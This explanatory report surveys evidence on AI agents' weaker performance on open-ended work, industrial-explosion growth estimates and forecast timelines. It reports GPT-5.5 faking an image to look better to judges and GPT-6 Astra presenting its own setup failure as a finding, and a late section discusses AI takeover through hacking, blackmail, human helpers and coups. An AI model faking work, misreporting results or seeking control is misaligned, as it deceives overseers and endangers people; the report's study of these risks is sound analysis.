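Agents do much worse when people have to judge the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the same model ordinary tasks from their workplace, the research group Epoch AI. Its work met 65% of the requirements an employee would have to meet. These percentages understate the difference, because the model solved nearly every mathematics problem, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back its work on every office task.

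### Code that passes the tests

Software is a good place to measure this gap because a computer can test code and a person can judge it. The well-known benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source projects, and its automatic grader accepts any solution that passes the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code), four people who maintain three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the problems, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

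The maintainers also judged 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore measured the AI models against that 68% rather than against 100%. Even so, about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem.

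METR's results are good evidence of a gap between test scores and the share of solutions that maintainers would accept, but weak evidence that the gap is growing. The share maintainers would accept rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. When METR counted only the best models of their time, the difference shrank to about 4 points, with a very wide margin of error. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model it tested dates from September 2025.

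Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can reject other changes that work equally well. In a small check of rejected solutions, METR found this on only one of 27 problems.

Code that needs repair can still save a programmer time overall, or it can slow them down. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who did 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and still believed afterwards that it had saved them 20%.

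That result is out of date, though people still cite it. METR repeated the experiment with tools from late 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though in both groups the margin of error included no effect. The true time savings were probably larger, because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial missed some of the tasks where AI helps most.

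### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients commissioned from freelancers. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The average project took about 25 hours and was worth roughly $580. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

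When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the increase probably comes from a better set-up, in which the newer agents could use more than 30 professional programs and a second agent criticised their drafts. Fable 5's work could still look better than it was. When it had to redesign an engagement ring around a different stone, the result was much better than earlier models', but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work.

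The researchers gave Fable 5 a budget of up to $150 per project. If every attempt used the full amount, each acceptable result would cost about $950 in computing, more than the average value of the projects. Many attempts presumably cost less, and a client who knew which projects suit an agent could avoid most of the failures. But someone would still have to check the work, because AI isn't yet good enough at checking it.

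The researchers built an AI judge and adjusted it until its ratings of the earlier models matched people's. It rated the newer models far too highly, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, although it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was misshapen. A judge would have to open the 3D file to detect this, and operating professional software is among agents' weakest skills. Training agents to score well with such a judge might therefore teach them to produce convincing fakes.

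METR's usual measure of ability, the length of task an agent can complete, doesn't work on these projects, because agents did no worse on the ones that had taken people longer. Agents still can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they can produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

The freelance market is also changing as AI improves. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. A fixed set of older projects can't show how well agents would do on this new work.

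### An office and a shop

According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's office test used six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that need judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still put far too much into its chart.

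The newest models didn't pass either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for employees.

The test somewhat understates progress, however. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If researchers remove each task once AI masters it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails. New benchmarks have a similar bias, since their designers look for tasks that current models can't do. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a benchmark built from high-value professional work such as chip design and trading, on which the best model scores only 12%. That leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, but it doesn't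 mean AI can do only 12% of such work.

Running a business is even messier, because customers and suppliers have their own goals. The podcaster Wiblin (2026) describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

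In an early experiment of this kind, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office in 2025. Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they cost and giving discounts to people who asked. With newer models and better tools, the shop was mostly profitable by the end of the year. But an agent running a shop may have to deal with customers who try to talk it into bad deals, a difficulty that mathematical problems don't pose. In December, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked the agent running a similar shop into giving away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5.

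### Waymo's driverless cars

Driving has a partial answer key, since a crash is a failure, but nobody can list the right response to everything that happens on a road. Google began testing self-driving cars in 2009, and within about two years they had completed ten difficult 100-mile routes in California. Building a business took much longer. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016 and launched a paid service near Phoenix in late 2018, mostly with a person ready to take over. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in October 2020, but didn't begin offering the public driverless freeway rides until November 2025. Once the cars worked, the service grew quickly, from about 10,000 rides a week in mid-2023 to more than half a million in November 2026.

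Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself and chooses where its cars drive, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

Waymo's 270 million miles are too few to judge how its cars handle the rarest events. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, or about three over that distance. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a billion miles, the chance that Waymo's cars have met it is only about one in four.

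On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides across the United States, for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

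Most human drivers would understand what a line of patrol cars meant, even if they had never seen one before. Cars that share software can also make the same mistake, as several did here, whereas human mistakes vary more. The cars can therefore have a low average crash rate even if many of them handle an unusual situation badly at once.

When cars share software, one correction can reach all of them, but finding that correction may take several attempts. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent this. Carscoops reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

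Some problems appear only in deployment. Waymo's software could already handle a junction with dead traffic lights when a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025. But so many cars requested confirmation from staff at once that the requests backed up, and stationary cars blocked streets. Engineers can easily simulate one dead traffic light, and after the power cut they could simulate thousands, but a simulator can include only situations that someone has thought of.

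Waymo's history is a poor guide to how long other jobs will take. A driving error can kill people, so the company had good reason to go slowly, and for most of that time its software was far less capable than today's. Waymo's history is also evidence about AI's mastery of other fields and its effects on the economy rather than about AI research, because AI companies can train better models without waiting for Waymo.

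### Do organisations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones, and plan to test agents regularly on long, messy projects.

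Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the obstacles as permanent. In their view, anyone who points to the slowness of clinical trials should also ask whether computer simulations or reformed regulators could make the testing faster. They criticise people who want to preserve existing institutions for their own sake, and mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Arvind Narayanan gives a historical example in a keynote speech, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove everything through gears and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came from rearranging the factory around machines that could stand anywhere. This also meant changing how workers were trained and hired, and it took about 40 years.

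AI could spread faster than electric motors did in factories, because it can help to plan its own use. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start. But they need time to win customers and permits, and the slow adoption of electric motors is a good reason not to expect large economic effects as soon as a model can do a job.

Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work, so if agents did it instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would be finished only 1.5 times as fast. He thinks the other two parts are arguably growing as coding gets cheaper, though agents may take over some of that work too, as they have begun to do with code review.

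Narayanan also argues that an average score doesn't show how reliable an agent is. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70 of 100 tasks, so a company could safely give it those 70. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, which would make it nearly useless for automation. His team at Princeton tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, measured by qualities such as consistency and the ability of models to recognise their own mistakes, rose by only five to ten percentage points.

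Weak reliability is a good reason for caution where errors have serious consequences. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, discusses a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two thirds of cases in practice.

The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that slow deployment can also hold back the models themselves, because companies then earn less revenue and learn less about where their models fail.

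The evidence for a gap between checkable and open-ended work is strong, but whether the gap is growing depends partly on how it is measured. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's success rate rose by only 13 percentage points in less than a year, while leading models reached nearly perfect scores in mathematics. The gap therefore grew in percentage points. But the same rise made the best agent six times as likely to complete a project, and a mathematics score that has already reached 98% cannot improve by that factor.

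### What adoption figures can show

Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of American businesses use AI, and that more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of American employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies report any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

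A business may avoid a useful AI tool because its managers are busy, its data are disorganised or its lawyers are worried, so these figures are an imperfect measure of what AI can do. Narayanan suggests that people who tried AI without much success may instead know something about its limits that AI companies don't. Both explanations are probably true for different businesses. The high share among computing firms fits either explanation, since these firms are used to new software and much of their work is easy to test.

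The figures also count businesses rather than work, so a company where one person occasionally asks a chatbot to tidy an email may count the same as one whose agents write most of its code. The share of companies reporting an effect on profit could stay unchanged even if the effect grew much larger at some of them.

### How quickly does the gap close?

People who expect rapid progress reply that the gap has closed quickly wherever someone has built a good measure and suitable training tasks. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. On a more practical test, of computer use, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its predecessor.

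FrontierCode is a new benchmark for code quality, the weakness that METR's maintainers noticed. It tests whether models can solve difficult problems while keeping to the standards of a professional code base. Anthropic reports scores of 29.3% for Fable 5 and 13.4% for Opus 4.8 on the hardest part, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*.

Progress also seems broader than the reply assumes. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI's performance on more than 6,000 tasks from across the American economy, collecting over 60,000 evaluations. They found little sign of sudden jumps in a few kinds of work, and mostly saw steady improvement across many. But these were text-based tasks that a language model can attempt, so the result is little evidence about managing a café or driving through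 roadworks.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI for tasks done entirely on a computer, using a definition that excludes physical work and dealing with people (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He still finds important gaps, but they are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

They are presumably also harder to train away, and most jobs have no good measure at all. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations have a task with at least five test questions in the public benchmarks it examined. These include 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of 89 for healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells training data, so it has an interest in pointing out the missing tests. Still, if agents get good at what they can practise, as Reed argues, someone will have to build measures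 for the other occupations or find a method that doesn't need them.

Even existing measures may not remain useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Low use today is still weak evidence about next year's models. An agent that does 65% of a task well leaves a person to find and fix the rest, so a company may have little reason to adopt it. Once the agent usually gets the whole task right, as with Epoch AI's charts, the company can hand the task over. Adoption could therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly, one task after another.

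A rough extrapolation from the Remote Labor Index suggests that agents could match professionals on most of its projects within two years. The success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, a roughly sevenfold increase in the odds of success. Another sevenfold increase in the odds would bring the rate to 58%, and one more would bring it to 91%. The pace may not last, because part of the gain came from better tools and the remaining projects may be harder. None of the 240 projects requires an agent to keep a difficult customer, supervise staff or live with the results of a decision for five years.

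## How fast could robots, factories, chip plants and power supply grow?

If AI overcame these weaknesses and superintelligence were running in a few companies' data centres, it would have to start with the robots, factories and power stations people had already built. How quickly it could change the physical world would depend on how fast it could build more of them and how much building its plans required.

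In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho say they think this half of the question has had far too little attention. They quote Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would, within a year or two, probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or machines that build things molecule by molecule. Denain and Ho find it plausible that automated AI research would leave human experts far behind, but they say hardly anyone has worked out how hard it would be to build technologies like these. For example, a Dyson sphere, which surrounds a star with solar collectors, may need more than a large supply of brilliant workers.

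Denain and Ho suggest picking one technology, assuming a particular number of AI workers with stated abilities and machinery, and estimating how long the job would take. Engineers have reasoned like this before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket reached it. Denain and Ho admit that they chose successful examples.

The method is more conclusive when the answer is yes. If a billion AIs as good as the top human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. But smarter AIs might succeed even if the expert-level ones would fail, so a negative answer mainly helps optimists identify which extra abilities they are assuming.

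### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's researchers call it an "industrial explosion" when robots and factories build more robots and factories. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine machines that extract materials, make parts, assemble robots, and build power plants and the chips for the AI that controls them. Growth would speed up if the larger AI population also found improvements, as in the economic models where machines do all the work.

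In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three phases. In the first, AI directs human labour. It could watch through a camera and tell an untrained worker which valve to open next, so a factory could expand without waiting for robots or for people to learn the trade. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Output can't keep rising this way for long, because the number of workers doesn't grow with the number of factories.

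In the second phase, robots replace those workers, and the whole system can reproduce itself. Davidson and Hadshar put the initial doubling time at about a year. The third phase is atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines assemble materials atom by atom. They thought these machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, partly because living cells do. This phase is by far the most speculative, since nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind.

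Growth would probably be slower than these figures at first. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots.

### Where the one-year doubling time comes from

The most detailed estimate is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes that AI can do all human work but invents nothing new, and uses American input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from each of the others. The tables show, for example, how much electricity and machinery it takes to make a given amount of aluminium.

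The simplest case is an economy with one kind of factory, which makes everything, including more factories. If $100 million worth of factories yields $59 million of goods each year, net of materials and wear, and all of it goes into new factories, capacity doubles in about 14 months. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder extends the calculation to hundreds of industries by finding the mix in which all of them can grow at the same rate, each supplying what the others need. The resulting growth rate is 0.59 a year for factories running as hard as they could in a national emergency, after allowing for poorer ores and construction delays.

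Today's economy doesn't grow like this because extra factories would have no one to work in them. Americans therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would supply the missing labor cheaply. A $30,000 robot that worked nonstop and replaced a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. Binder finds that the doubling time would be 20 months if people consumed half of the output.

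An economy that makes mostly consumer goods and services can't switch to this growth immediately. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* estimates that energy output, a rough measure of the size of the whole economy, would take four to five years to double after full automation. Output of machinery and metals could double within months because it starts small, but energy is already a large industry and is expensive to expand. If half of output is reinvested and construction adds a six-month delay, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

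If 100,000 robots could each do one person's job and their number doubled every year, they would take a little over 15 years to match the world's workforce of about 3.6 billion, a 36,000-fold increase. A robot working around the clock puts in the hours of about four full-time employees, which saves two doublings and cuts the time to 13 years. In the fastest version of Binder's model, there are over 20 million robots about four years after full automation. Starting from 20 million and doubling every year, robots working around the clock would need another five and a half years. Three years before matching the human workforce, they would still be doing only an eighth as much work as people.

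### What companies can build in 2026

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Euronews reported in October that ASML could not meet demand from AI (*ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026). Demand will probably exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and customers are eager to place orders for 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). If capacity grew by 30% a year, it would double in 2.6 years.

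The chipmaking machines also need a plant to house them. Even TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes less advanced chips than the company's Arizona plant, took a little under three years from the start of construction to volume production.

Power equipment is just as scarce. GE Vernova, one of the three big makers of gas turbines, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) reports backlogs of 69 gigawatts at Siemens Energy and 35 at Mitsubishi. Arkolith's *GE Vernova's 116 GW Backlog Tests AI Power Demand* puts GE Vernova's output at 20 gigawatts a year, with plans for 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. At the 2026 rate,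 GE Vernova would need nearly six years to clear its existing backlog.

A company facing a five-year wait for a turbine can get electricity sooner by buying solar panels, batteries and smaller engines. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI started up a large data centre in Memphis 122 days after work began, partly by running portable gas turbines on the site. Grid connections usually take longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its connection request to commercial operation. Large transformers take 24 to 36 months to arrive, according to Clean Power Press' *Gas turbine lead times 2026*.

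Robot production is growing much faster, but from a very small base. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). Other counts for the same six months range from 19,100 worldwide (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026) to more than 40,000 from China alone (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body gave the highest figure.

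Most of these robots can't do much useful work, according to Denain and Rivière, and buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. Chinese manufacturers have put some on pilot factory lines. Robots with simple grippers can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and industrial arms have repeated programmed movements with great precision for decades. The American company Figure said in late 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant. That is real factory work, but it is one repetitive task in a place arranged for it, unlike plumbing, where the pipes differ from house to house.

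Binder thinks control, rather than hardware, has held robots back. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery, so a machine with a competent operator can do skilled physical work. If superintelligence could operate them, robots might improve quickly. It would still have to learn to control them, and somebody would have to make billions of them.

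The table compares the pace of some of these industries with Binder's calculations.

| What grows | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot output | 6 months | trend, 2022–2025 |
| Industrial robot arm output | about 8 years | trend, 2022–2025 |
| ASML's capacity | 2.6 years | planned growth of 30% a year |
| GE Vernova's turbine output | about 7 years | company plans, 2026–2030 |
| A fully automated economy | about 1 year | input-output tables |

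### Which limits are physical?

The laws of physics would allow much faster growth than any of the industrial plans in the table. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder asks how soon a power system could produce the energy needed to build another like it. Existing solar plants take about a year, but much of their material is there to survive decades of weather. A flimsy system built to last one year could do so in about ten days, even with storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line. After adding the factories and transport delays, Binder finds that the system's capacity could double every ten days to a month.

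Nobody has built such a system, and it relies on a type of solar cell that companies don't yet make at scale. A few doublings of world power supply this way would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, though Binder thinks seawater could provide the iodine and a different design could avoid the caesium. Chips and robots might limit growth more than energy does, and Binder says their long supply chains make them harder to analyse from basic physics. The calculation therefore gives good reason to think that physics doesn't require a five-year wait for electricity, but it is a poor guide to how fast everything else could grow.

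Much of the wait for turbines comes from manufacturers' caution about investing in new capacity. They have good reason to be cautious, because an earlier boom ended around the dot-com crash and left the industry with excess capacity, according to Utility Dive's *5 year waits and rising costs*. Suppliers of robot parts also have little incentive to build production lines while demand is low, and robots stay expensive while volumes are low, as McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* explains. Robots that could do most manual jobs would give suppliers a reason to expand at once, but the new lines would still take months or years to build.

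A shortage of skilled workers is a separate problem. Turbine makers are spending heavily but lack specialised workers and components, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. TSMC blamed delays in Arizona on a shortage of people who could install its equipment. AI might relieve these labour shortages if workers following its instructions through a headset can do jobs that now take years of experience.

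Permits and politics account for much of the rest. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, whereas Denain and Rivière say equivalent projects outside China typically take two years or more. The time concrete takes to set doesn't explain that difference. Local opposition can also stop a project. The research group Data Center Watch found that by early 2025 opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data centres. An AI could write a permit application in minutes, but that wouldn't bring the public hearing forward or persuade residents to accept a power station.

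Binder replies that regulation would only move the construction elsewhere. If one state or country banned the robots, another would take the profits and perhaps a military lead. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian regimes might have an advantage here. But a country that welcomes factories may not be able to equip them. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so a few governments can slow the most advanced part of the build-out even when others want to go ahead.

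### Wartime factories and fruit flies

People who expect rapid growth often point to the Second World War, when American car makers switched to tanks and aircraft. Denain and Rivière calculate that growth in fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year, which means doubling about every eight months. Tank production grew 4.5-fold a year. Both are faster than the 14-month doubling that Binder calculates for a whole economy. But the arms factories could take steel, machine tools and workers from the rest of the economy, which isn't possible when all heavy industry has to grow at once. Even with lavish government funding, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

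Binder's model suggests that converting old factories would help little. In the model, the economy can dismantle some of its $50 trillion of buildings and equipment and reuse the parts, but this saves a few months at most. People still need most of what existing factories make, and much of the other property is housing. Running existing equipment day and night helps far more, cutting the time energy output takes to double for the first time from 4.3 years to 2.4, not counting construction delays.

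Denain and Rivière get more modest robot numbers by looking for the scarcest parts. The tightest constraint is reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about three million of one important type each year and a typical humanoid uses six, so current output could supply at most 500,000 humanoids, and only if nobody else bought any. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume people run the expansion and robots don't help build robots, so superintelligence might exceed these numbers.

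Living things show that complicated machinery can reproduce fast. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* proposes breeding biological robots from something like fruit flies, which can double their mass every one to three days, and having them build ordinary factories and mines. The robots wouldn't depend on global supply chains. Binder notes that some microalgae double in a couple of hours but can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. Denain and Ho accept that organisms prove fast doubling is possible, but consider the analogy weak evidence about AI. Factories also need other factories to supply them, unlike flies, which find their food ready-made.

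Designers could avoid some scarce materials and parts. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and a robot with good software may manage with a simple gripper instead of a hand containing dozens of motors. Chips are harder to avoid. In the comments on part 1 of Binder's series, one reader argues that chip-making could become the bottleneck, perhaps after the fourth doubling rather than the first, because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. Binder answers that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that building more plants at once can make up for long delays. The discussion also raises the possibility of using older chip-making methods, which don't need ASML's best machines.

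The worry that an input-output table could miss bottlenecks seems hard to dismiss. The table averages millions of products into a few hundred industries, so a single irreplaceable machine doesn't show up in it, and Binder acknowledges that a chip bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine has more than 100,000 parts from a long chain of specialised suppliers, and spending more money can't immediately double the output of a sole supplier.

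Some of those suppliers' knowledge isn't written down either. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Superintelligence would read the papers better than those physicists did, and it could interview experts or watch them through cameras. But it would need the experts' cooperation, or time to rediscover what they know by trial and error.

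*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if AI could never take over some essential physical task, the economy would stay dependent on human labour, even with unlimited computing power. Binder replies that workers freed from other jobs could fill such gaps until AI learned the remaining tasks. This works for jobs that most people can learn, such as carrying and cleaning, but not for work that requires a skill only a few hundred people have.

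A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. The comment is fair, because Binder's figures assume that AI has already learned every job and that owners reinvest most of what they produce. If both are true, doubling times of one to two years look reasonable after a slower start. The weekly doubling times that Davidson and MacAskill discuss would need new technology and almost no delays between suppliers.

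### Would an AI need to build anything first?

Some people think the speed of construction hardly matters for the danger from AI, because superintelligence could take control of the world before building any factories. It could break into computer systems, earn or steal money, and persuade, pay or blackmail people into doing its physical work.

History offers some support. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred men and captured the Aztec capital two years later with the help of tens of thousands of local allies. In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo used this and similar conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. The Spaniards didn't need a large industrial base in Mexico because they exploited existing conflicts. Smallpox also helped them, and the Aztecs' enemies had their own reasons to fight.

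Plotters have likewise seized governments by winning over a few officers rather than by building an army. Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden argued in 2025 that AI could make this easier for a small group, because coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials would not refuse if the plotters controlled them. Replacing office staff takes only software, but replacing infantry takes many robots, so even this route may depend partly on manufacturing.

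Binder looks at power that comes from production. Military strength depends on industrial capacity, and in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. Gaining power this way would take years, and rivals would see the new factories and power lines on satellite images. They could build their own, impose sanctions or attack.

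A takeover through software and human helpers could be much faster and harder to detect, but it has its own weak points. Helpers may report the plan, make mistakes or lack the practical skill for laboratory procedures. Other governments and companies would also have powerful AI and could use it to find intruders. An AI that killed or alienated most people would lose the workers who run the power stations, repair the cooling systems and make the replacement chips. Until robots could do all of that work, the AI would have to keep millions of workers willing, deceived or afraid.

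So an AI might need no new factories to gain control over people, but it would need many robots to survive without people. If it ruled through a captured government, it could have human workers build the factories afterwards. Slow construction therefore offers real protection against an AI that would replace people, but much less against one that would keep using their labor. How long it would delay an AI that would replace people depends on how few workers could maintain a minimal supply of power and chips. That number is probably far below 3.6 billion, and Denain and Ho want people to make estimates of this kind.

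## When do forecasters expect it, and why do their dates differ by decades?

As of late 2026, published forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century. An AI that could take control using only software and human helpers might do so years before one that had to build robots first, so two people who agree about the technology can give very different dates depending on which event they mean. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people may be counting down to, including an AI with a particular ability, an effect on the physical world, a point of no return and human extinction.

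### Which milestone?

Some forecasts are only about AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) about an AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no people involved. He didn't expect this in 2026, but thought a demonstration with a less advanced model might come within a year or two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on it than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also forecasts a harder milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks.

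Dwarkesh Patel's milestone is similar to that second one. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He emphasizes control more than Patel does. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he describes AI so much better than people at almost everything that people would have very little chance of controlling it.

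The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the milestone they are asked about. The AI has to beat only a 90th-percentile professional, not the world's best, but it must do so in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost at most five times as much as human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. A secret system that had taken over an AI company's research would not count, and a single occupation in which AI still fell short could delay the date for years.

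Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book gives one date for human-level AI and another for the singularity, the year in which people would create machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. By contrast, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and the American public about a single achievement, a Nobel-level discovery, in *The AI expectations gap*.

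| Who | Date of forecast | Exact milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity, as defined above | 2045 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor without people | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
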